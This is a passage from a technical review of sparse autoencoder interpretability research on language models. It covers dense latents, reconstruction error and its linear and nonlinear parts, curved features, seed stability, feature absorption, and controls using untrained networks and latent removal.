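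The classes cover the largest share of dense latents at the end of the model. At layer 25, nullspace latents are 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents are 20%. If no latent belongs to both classes, they cover about 63 of the 105, leaving about 42 for the other four classes and for latents that fit none. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents over the whole model, so coverage at other depths must be lower on average than at layer 25. It is probably patchy in the middle layers, where sentence, paragraph, alphabet and nullspace latents are rare or absent. The eleven best context-binding pairs come from five layers, with at most three pairs per layer.

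Some of the unexplained majority may not be meaningful. Sun and colleagues expect some dense latents to be noisy combinations of sparse features, but they have no way to tell these apart from directions that are dense in the model itself. Their classification also comes mainly from one model and one kind of dictionary, with a single width and sparsity setting per layer.

### Penalties that remove dense latents

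Before this work, many researchers suspected that dense latents were a side effect of training, and there is some support for this. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with many active latents per token can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them all the time. In their dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, many dense latents began to appear when 256 latents were active per token, and especially at 512. These dictionaries also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

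Smith and colleagues explain why a sparsity penalty can allow dense latents even at a low L0. The average L0 per token is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so penalizing it controls their average frequency but not the spread. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 latents has an L0 of 20 if every latent fires on 2% of tokens, or if 20 latents fire on 50% of tokens and the other 980 fire on about 1%. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training will favor the second dictionary if it reconstructs even slightly better.

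Their solution adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and $p_0$ is the frequency above which the squared term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 24 for the first dictionary and 71 for the second. The penalty on rare latents is almost the same as before.

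The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and barely changed the distribution of the rest. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared favorably with gated and TopK dictionaries. The comparison with gated dictionaries is a little surprising, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned in 2024 that removing high-frequency latents might bring JumpReLU dictionaries back to about the accuracy of gated ones, which have fewer such latents. McDougall and colleagues later used an aggressive version of the penalty for Gemma 3 and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

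Frequency-weighted label scores stayed about the same or improved, which is a modest gain if dense latents were the main obstacle to labeling. Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty may split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on their section of the update, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected that dense latents might span a subspace that the model uses. Splitting them could then raise label scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible.

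A penalty can remove dense latents without contradicting the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues. The penalty changes how a dictionary represents the dense subspace, but the subspace stays in the activations. Whatever the new latents fail to represent becomes reconstruction error.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues instead gave the dense part its own component, a small linear channel with 24 dimensions alongside the dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing what the channel had absorbed multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components. It also reduced the accuracy of a topic classifier from 98.7% to chance. These results suggest that the model depends on the dense activity, which is therefore not just noise,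 and that dense latents are an awkward way to represent it. However, the 24 dimensions remain unnamed.

### Is a function a name?

A label such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" names a topic in the text, and a scorer can test it by reading passages. Most explanations of dense latents instead describe the latent's function. The share of dense latents that people can name depends heavily on whether these descriptions count as names.

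It seems reasonable to count a functional label if people can understand it and use it to make predictions that could be wrong. "Tracks how far the text has gone since the last paragraph break" meets this standard, because anyone who can see the break can predict the activation. The label may still fail the usual automated tests, because the short passages they use often leave out the paragraph break.

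The label "regulates entropy" describes an effect, so testing it requires an intervention, which worked for one pair of latents. The pair's correlation with entropy also supports a label for when it is active, such as "the model is unsure what comes next". This label is easy to understand, but a scorer would need to see the model's predictions to use it. Alphabet latents have equally clear names that also describe the output, such as "makes words starting with R more likely".

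It is less clear whether the other classes count as features that people can name. "The idea currently active in this text" describes the role of a context-binding latent, but a person has to read the document to know what the latent represents there. "First principal component" describes a direction statistically without explaining what it represents in the model. Researchers can locate a nullspace latent that has no measurable effect on entropy, but they don't know what it does.

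At layer 25, a rule that accepts only topics in the text would therefore leave both of the largest classes unnamed. A rule that also accepts functions would add the alphabet latents, which are 20% of the dense latents, and the nullspace latents that have been shown to regulate entropy. Together, these would make up between 20% and 60% of the dense latents, depending on how many nullspace latents turn out to regulate entropy.

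## What is in the part of the activations that the dictionary misses?

Every dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activations. Some of the missing activity looks like ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. But in the middle layers of two Gemma models, another part stays about the same size however many latents researchers add. Errors introduced by the dictionaries probably explain much of this part, though it could also contain structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent well.

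### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for two different things that dictionaries miss. *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?* (Olah, 2024) uses it for features so rare that current dictionaries don't contain them. Anthropic had recently extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude. Some of these represented San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighborhood, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. Rare features could be the vast majority of all features, although each one matters little, and some may be too rare for anyone to extract.

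Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for reconstruction error, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, which researchers can measure on any token.

A dictionary can miss most of a network's features and still have a small reconstruction error, because rarely active features add little to the average error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers a model in which the $i$-th most common feature is active with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If all features are equally strong and the dictionary learns the $N$ most common ones, the unexplained variance shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$. A dictionary of 10 million features then misses only about 0.02% of the variance if $\alpha = 0.5$, but about 19% if $\alpha = 0.1$. In both cases it misses infinitely many features. Nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for real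 networks.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, shows how much the two kinds of dark matter can differ. Korznikov's team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on them. Two widely used kinds of dictionary explained up to 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the features had a closely matching latent, and almost all of these were among the most common features.

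### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changes with the size of the dictionary. Their normalized error is the same as FVU. For GPT-4, with $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that works out as

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term doesn't contain $n$, so it sets a floor on the error. With 32 active latents, the floor is about 0.20. For a dictionary of 16 million latents, the formula gives a total error of about 0.30, two thirds of which is the floor. Halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents, or more than a billion, and would only reduce the total to 0.25.

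The fit by Engels and colleagues for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has a similar shape. It gives an FVU of 0.31 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.22 for one of a million, with a floor of 0.186.

Rare features alone would not produce a floor in Michaud and colleagues' model, because the error would keep falling toward zero as the dictionary learned more of them. If the floor is real, something else must contribute to it. A control experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to Gao and colleagues' main suggestion, unstructured noise. Making the dictionary ten times as wide lowered the error by only about 9% on random Gaussian data, compared with about 45% on activations from GPT-2 Small. Noise in the activations would therefore add an almost constant amount to the error as the dictionary grows.

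But anything else that shrinks very slowly would also look like a constant. Shi and colleagues point out that the floor is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone has measured, and doesn't prove that every method would leave the same error.

### Splitting the error with a linear map

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, by testing how well they could predict it from the original activation. They fitted the matrix $B$ and offset $c$ that minimize

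$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Bx + c - e(x)\|^2$$

and split the error into two parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - (Bx + c)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dates but none for French text, and the directions for dates and French are perpendicular. The error then contains all of the activation's French content. A linear map can predict this error exactly by copying the activation's component along the French direction.

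Now suppose the date latent outputs 0 for values below 1. A date value of 0.5 then leaves an error of 0.5, while a value of 3 leaves no error. No linear map can predict this error, because one that correctly predicts 0 for a value of 0 and 0.5 for a value of 0.5 would also predict 3 for a value of 3.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources, which should behave differently:

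| Source of error | Can a linear map predict it? | Does it shrink in a wider dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Features the dictionary hasn't learned | Mostly, if their directions overlap little with the others | Yes |
| Dense activity that a few latents can't represent | Partly | No |
| Mistakes on features the dictionary has learned | Hardly | No |

The last source is called introduced error because the dictionary adds it. The dense activity could be noise or structure that doesn't fit into a small number of directions.

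Shi and colleagues tested 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted the maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and predicted less for dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents. The researchers caution that these percentages are averages that weight every coordinate of the error equally, however much it varies. The percentages are therefore not exactly shares of the total error.

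The maps predicted more than shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short. If they had predicted only shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as dictionaries got wider at the same L0, while linear error shrank. This fits the idea that wider dictionaries learn features that narrower ones miss, and that these features had been in the linear error. The fitted floor is higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in an enormous dictionary. The table suggests that this remaining error comes from dense activity.

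At the four other layers for which the researchers show detailed results, however, nonlinear error fell somewhat in wider dictionaries, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. It also fell when more latents were active per token. Constant nonlinear error has therefore been shown only for two middle layers at a fixed sparsity.

### Predicting the size of the error

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the error on each token. A linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

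If the error is a sum of missing features, a linear formula should be able to predict its squared length. Suppose a missing feature is either off or at a value of 3, and its direction is perpendicular to the others. When it's on, it adds 9 to the squared length, which is 3 times its value. If every missing feature is perpendicular to the others and has a single value when on, a formula that multiplies each feature's value by the right number and adds up the results will give the squared length exactly. The prediction gets worse if the features' directions overlap or the features take many different values.

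The activations pass this test almost perfectly. The nonlinear error does clearly worse than the linear error, which is some evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

Large dictionaries also tend to have high error on the same tokens as small ones. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small dictionary's error on a token predicted a larger one's error well. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same. If some contexts are consistently hard to reconstruct, a wider dictionary of the same kind may not help much with them.

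### Four tests of the nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues then ran four tests to find out whether the nonlinear error differs from the linear error and whether they could reduce it.

The researchers first trained new dictionaries on the two kinds of error. To make the comparison fair, they chose a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear. The new dictionary for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 1,000 latents from each. The labels for the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those for the linear error at every level of activation strength.

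The researchers also tested whether the model needs the missing activity. They added one kind of error back to the reconstruction, ran the model on the result, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored. Both kinds restored roughly as much as their size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error.

The researchers also tried to improve the reconstruction while keeping the dictionary's directions and the number of active latents fixed. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a method that searches for better activations on each token. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. They suggest that the search mostly fixed easy problems such as shrinkage.

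The fourth test used dictionary reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, because these might contain information that the layer-20 dictionary lost. Each reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but some of this is expected because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

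### Nonlinear does not mean unnameable

The tests don't support a sharp division between linear error that contains features people could name and nonlinear error that contains features they couldn't. The dictionary trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of that error's variance. The gap of 5 points in label accuracy is also small compared with the gap of more than 20 points between the upper and lower quartiles of latents in Paulo and colleagues' study of labels.

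These labels aren't proof of undiscovered concepts either. If the original dictionary often makes the same mistake on legal text, a new dictionary could learn a latent for that mistake. An explainer could then correctly label the latent "legal text", even though the model has no additional feature for legal text.

The test on the model's accuracy is ambiguous for a similar reason. Adding back the nonlinear error could help because the error contains features that the model uses, or because it cancels the dictionary's mistakes. Either way, the result is evidence that the nonlinear error isn't only noise in the activations that the model ignores, since restoring such noise wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

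Engels and colleagues' best evidence that nonlinear error comes mainly from mistakes is a simulation. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so they knew which latents each one contained. They then hid some latents, added random noise to the input to imitate dense activity, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise, so the method can distinguish the two quite well, at least in this artificial case.

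But it failed in another simulation, where the researchers built activations from 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. Even without noise, hiding some of the features changed the nonlinear part of the error, which was supposed to stay constant. The hidden features were all ordinary one-dimensional ones, so even these can show up as nonlinear error when they are missing. When there are far more features than dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and a linear map can't always separate the missing ones from the rest.

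Real activations are probably more like the first simulation, but it is hard to know how much more. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that artificial activations resemble real ones only when their latents have realistic sparsity and similarity to each other. Even then, small changes to real activations typically affect the model's output less than small changes to artificial ones. So a list of independent latents leaves out something about how they combine.

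The gradient pursuit result also complicates the case for introduced error. If most nonlinear error came from an encoder choosing the wrong latents, a better search should have reduced it noticeably, and it did not. The mistakes could instead come from slightly wrong directions or too low a limit on the number of active latents. Neither the simulations nor the tests can show how much of the nonlinear error comes from such mistakes and how much is structure in the model.

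### Dictionaries for one kind of text

If rare features are a large part of what's missing, a dictionary that covers only one subject should miss less. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this with medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They mention that Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. A latent for an uncommon borough or disease does little to improve a dictionary's reconstruction of activations on general text, but the same disease may be common in medical exam questions.

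Researchers trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). At every L0, the medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general ones from *Gemma Scope*, and the model made better predictions when it ran on their reconstructions. Examples of the medical latents include infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while the researchers' examples of *Gemma Scope* latents on medical text include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Labels for both sets scored above 0.9, so the scores alone would not show how much more informative the medical latents are about medicine.

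The remaining error was also harder to predict with a linear map. One would expect this if the medical dictionaries had learned many of the features that general dictionaries leave in the linear error.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries leave a smaller, more nonlinear remainder. Their measurements do show a smaller total error, but the nonlinear error is a larger share of the activations' variance than it is for *Gemma Scope*. For example, the total error might fall from 30% to 15% of the variance while the nonlinear part rises from 12% to 14%. The medical dictionaries may introduce more error themselves, perhaps because their training data was so limited. The results therefore support the idea that general dictionaries miss nameable features, but they don't show that training on one subject reduces nonlinear error.

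They also don't show that the method would work for a whole model. A medical dictionary doesn't have to represent source code or poetry, and covering every subject would require very many dictionaries.

Reconstruction error also depends on how familiar the text is. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unusual inputs activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors than typical ones. A figure for unexplained variance therefore applies only to the kind of text researchers measured it on.

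### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not be single directions. The days of the week, for example, could be points on a circle. Olah suggests that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to treat the days as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in the language models Mistral and Llama. Shi and colleagues cite a more recent case in which a model represents a character count along a curve.

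A sparse dictionary can approximate a circle, but this takes either more latents or more activity. Suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle, and the dictionary has latents in evenly spaced directions. If only one latent can be active at a time, and it always takes its best value, the unexplained variance is as follows:

| Latents around the circle | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
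| 8 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

With two active latents, four directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Curved features can therefore leave an error under a strict sparsity limit, but that error isn't necessarily permanent. Shi and colleagues also make this point.

Michaud and colleagues worry that curved features could use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. In their experiments, dictionaries trained on a circle kept improving slightly as they gained latents, each of which covered a smaller arc. They model this by assuming that a feature's remaining error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, splitting common curved features more and more finely reduces the loss more than learning new features does. When all features follow this rule, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers grows only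 as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would find only about 250 times as many features. In one of their simulations, one very common curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. Curved features could therefore be one reason so much of Olah's dark matter remains undiscovered.

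It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When Michaud and colleagues varied the strength of the artificial features as well as their position on the curve, the dictionaries stopped improving after relatively few latents. The researchers consider this arguably their most important observation, because real features may well vary in strength too.

Curved features also show that a poor fit to the dictionary is weak evidence about whether people can name a feature. "Day of the week" and "number of characters so far" are ordinary names, but a person who looked at latents for small arcs of the curve might write a separate, awkward label for each one and never notice the simple concept behind them.

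A harder case would be a feature that doesn't lie in any small set of directions, even a curved one. Engels and colleagues cite a study that found such features in small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The networks were trained on artificial tasks, so the study shows that these features are possible but not that they make up much of the error in large language models.

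### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 Small changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to show that dictionaries systematically miss something especially important.

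*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) argues that the random directions were the wrong comparison because they were equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A typical random direction is therefore one the model hardly uses, so moving an activation along it has little effect.

An earlier attempt to fix this problem moved each activation $x$ toward another activation $x'$. That direction, $x' - x$, subtracts the original activation, so moving along it erases some of what the model had represented and makes the comparison too harsh. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. They tried this with real activations and with random ones that had the same pattern of variation.

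With either version, the changes in the model's predictions were generally close to those from reconstruction errors. At layer 6, the match was good for dictionaries with a wide range of L0, but it varied considerably between layers, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

This reply removes most of the evidence that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. An error that affects the model about as much as the difference between two ordinary activations is very different from noise spread evenly in all directions. It probably lies in directions the model uses, as it would if the dictionary missed some features or made mistakes on the ones it learned.

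The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations and typically have large reconstruction errors. When the researchers moved activations in the direction of those errors, the predictions barely changed until the distance reached about 50, more than half the typical distance between two real activations. Beyond that, they changed sharply. The model therefore doesn't need much of what these dictionaries leave out, at least to predict the next token.

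## How can an artifact of the dictionary be told from structure in the model?

Researchers can use four tests to help separate artifacts, noise and unfamiliar structure. They can retrain the dictionary from another random starting point, or seed, change its width, train it on a network that has learned nothing, or remove latents and measure the effect on the model's output. No single test is decisive, partly because whether a latent has a good label does not determine whether it reflects something real in the model.

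| Test | Result that favors an artifact | Result that favors noise | Result that favors real structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | The latent disappears | Neither the latent nor its subspace comes back | The latent comes back, or other latents cover the same subspace |
| New width | The latent merges with others or gains exceptions | Extra latents have no consistent pattern | The latent stays, and new ones reduce the error |
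| Untrained network | Equally good latents appear there | Labels do no better than chance | The latent appears only after training |
| Removal | The output barely changes | The loss stays the same or falls | The output changes in a consistent way |

### Latents that come back with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent with a partner in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

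Only 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries trained with different seeds. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

Shared latents had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its match in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many patterns that people could name.

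In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a match, meaning a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The average latent had a match in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were narrower and only the decoder directions had to match.

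Stability also depends on the kind of dictionary. In dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty, 76 to 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, although these dictionaries explained less variance than those that keep the $k$ largest activations. This stability doesn't prove that their latents are more real, because a penalty that favors the same shortcut in every run can produce the same artifact each time.

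Unstable latents can also come from real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in one dictionary covered roughly the same subspace as those in another, as Sun and colleagues had found for dense latents. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen using 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct points in a plane, so each dictionary recovered the plane but represented it with different directions.

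The subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane, with an effective size of about 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. The artificial example therefore shows one way instability can arise, but not how many of a real model's unstable latents arise that way.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

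Wider dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones, as with the three latents for base64. The broad latent can then stop firing on inputs that a narrower latent covers, which researchers call absorption. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", the first may stop firing on "lion".

The sparsity penalty explains why training can favor absorption. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, $d_L$ for the first letter and $d_{\text{lion}}$ for the animal. Two latents can reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent can do it alone:

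$$d_L + d_{\text{lion}} = \sqrt{2}\,\left(\frac{d_L + d_{\text{lion}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The penalty is then only about $1.41\lambda$, and the reconstruction is just as good. The label "starts with L" is now wrong for lions, even though the network still represents their first letter.

Rewarding sparsity can also produce latents for combinations of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can capture these, but two latents have to fire for a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire. All nine would have perfect labels even though the network doesn't use any of them as a unit.

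Leask and colleagues tested what real dictionaries gain from extra width by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, one at a time. A latent is novel if adding it improves the reconstruction. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower dictionary already had that information, and the combined dictionary now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they mostly sorted latents by whether the narrower dictionary had a similar direction.

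In one dictionary for GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match in a dictionary half as wide. One of them responded to "make sure". Where this latent was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other text, while the wider dictionary's was 13% higher. Narrow dictionaries therefore leave out some things that are easy to name, and part of their reconstruction error is an artifact of their size.

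Other latents in the wider dictionaries looked like combinations of latents in the narrower ones. To break them down, the team trained a second dictionary of 2,304 entries on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. Each direction activated about four entries. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's entries, GPT-4o mini picked the latent's own label out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

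This is good evidence that many latents aren't basic units, but the model could still have a separate representation of Einstein. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the other 45% could be specific to individual latents.

### Data with known features

Artificial data allows a more direct test because researchers know which features the dictionary should find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also ran their experiment on 3,200 equally common artificial features. A TopK dictionary found 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK dictionary, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, explained about 67% of the variance but found only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found only 43%. Dictionaries trained on the same data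 can therefore leave almost none of the features unnamed or almost all of them, depending on a detail of training.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether such failures came from the encoder or from the dictionary's directions. They replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best activations on each input. This method recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but it still fell short when given the directions that the sparse autoencoder had learned.

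This may explain why Engels and colleagues barely reduced the nonlinear error when they improved the search but kept the same directions. A better search can't correct wrong directions. But artificial data is designed to fit the assumptions of sparse dictionaries, so these failures show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in a language model.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network hasn't learned any concepts, so good labels for its latents can't be evidence of learned concepts. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained token embeddings (the list of numbers that each token starts with), and in others they randomized those too. They sampled 100 latents per dictionary and scored the latents' labels by fuzzing.

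Scores for the trained and random networks were close only in the larger models. Another control gave each occurrence of a token a fresh list of random numbers, so "the" started with different numbers each time. Label scores then fell almost to chance. Features of an untrained network can therefore get good labels, but only if its activations relate consistently to the text.

A random network can preserve the relationship between features and the tokens they are active on. If its input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the features' directions but not their activations $z$. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small artificial networks that random layers can make activations look sparser than their input.

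In many of the settings that Heap and colleagues tested, dictionaries reconstructed the activations of trained networks and networks with random weights about equally well. Explaining much of the variance in activations therefore isn't evidence that a dictionary has found what the model learned.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with tests for specific concepts. On most of these, dictionaries for the trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than dictionaries for a random copy. Some of the difference comes from the networks themselves, since classifiers that read the residual stream directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model scored higher on one test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, but the researchers caution that this comparison is misleading because the random model's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy.

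Stability across seeds also separates the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although label scores could remain high. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clear difference between trained and untrained models without a dictionary, by looking for features in raw activation coordinates. None of the 175 features reached its cutoff in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, though 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. Random weights probably spread a token's identity over all the coordinates, so a dictionary can still find it but a search of a few coordinates can't.

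A latent that also appears in an untrained network may still be real. Trained models need to represent the current token too, so "fires on the word 'bank'" may be an accurate label in both networks. The control shows only that the label isn't evidence of something the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or limited how far the decoder directions could move from theirs. Label scores were 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, which is a serious problem for label scores. However, the decoder directions could still move considerably under this limit. They had to keep a similarity of 0.8 to their starting point, which allows a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in a stream of 2,304 dimensions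 typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

### Latents that disappear when a prompt becomes more specific

If each latent stands for one concept, adding a compatible adjective to a noun should mostly add latents, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." It compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

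Typically, 20 to 60% of the original latents stopped firing, and the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Some of this loss could be legitimate, because adding an adjective also changes the word before the noun and moves the noun to a later position, and some latents presumably track these changes.

Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, where a latent for yellow shovels might replace the one for shovels, lost latents at similar rates, which is evidence against absorption as the explanation. Bolik and colleagues also tested interference, in which newly active directions overlap with an existing latent and push it below its threshold. Adding random latent directions to the activations of Gemma models caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but these losses didn't tend to grow with depth as the original ones did. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60%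 of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information.

The lost latents tended to have slightly lower label scores than those that survived, usually within the error bars. But those bars show the spread between individual latents. Each average comes from up to 100 latents, so its uncertainty is only about a tenth as large, and a small difference could be real. If it is, lost latents may depend on context in ways that a short label doesn't capture, or more of them may be artifacts.

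### Removing latents

Removing a latent tests whether the model uses its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable latents from GPT-2's reconstructed activations. Unstable latents fire less than half as often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the team removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on variance explained and next-token loss.

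This suggests that seed-dependent latents matter little individually, but a small average effect doesn't mean they are noise. A latent for a rare word has almost no effect on average loss, even if the model depends on it whenever the word appears. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on dense subspaces, by contrast, the directions clearly affect the model but the latents are hard to label.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed latents for plural nouns from the activations of a plural subject in Pythia-70M, and the model switched to singular verbs. Removing latents for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Only some of the latents they found on plural nouns affected the verb. The others could have accurate labels and still play no part in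 verb agreement, whether they serve another purpose or none.

### How interference creates noise

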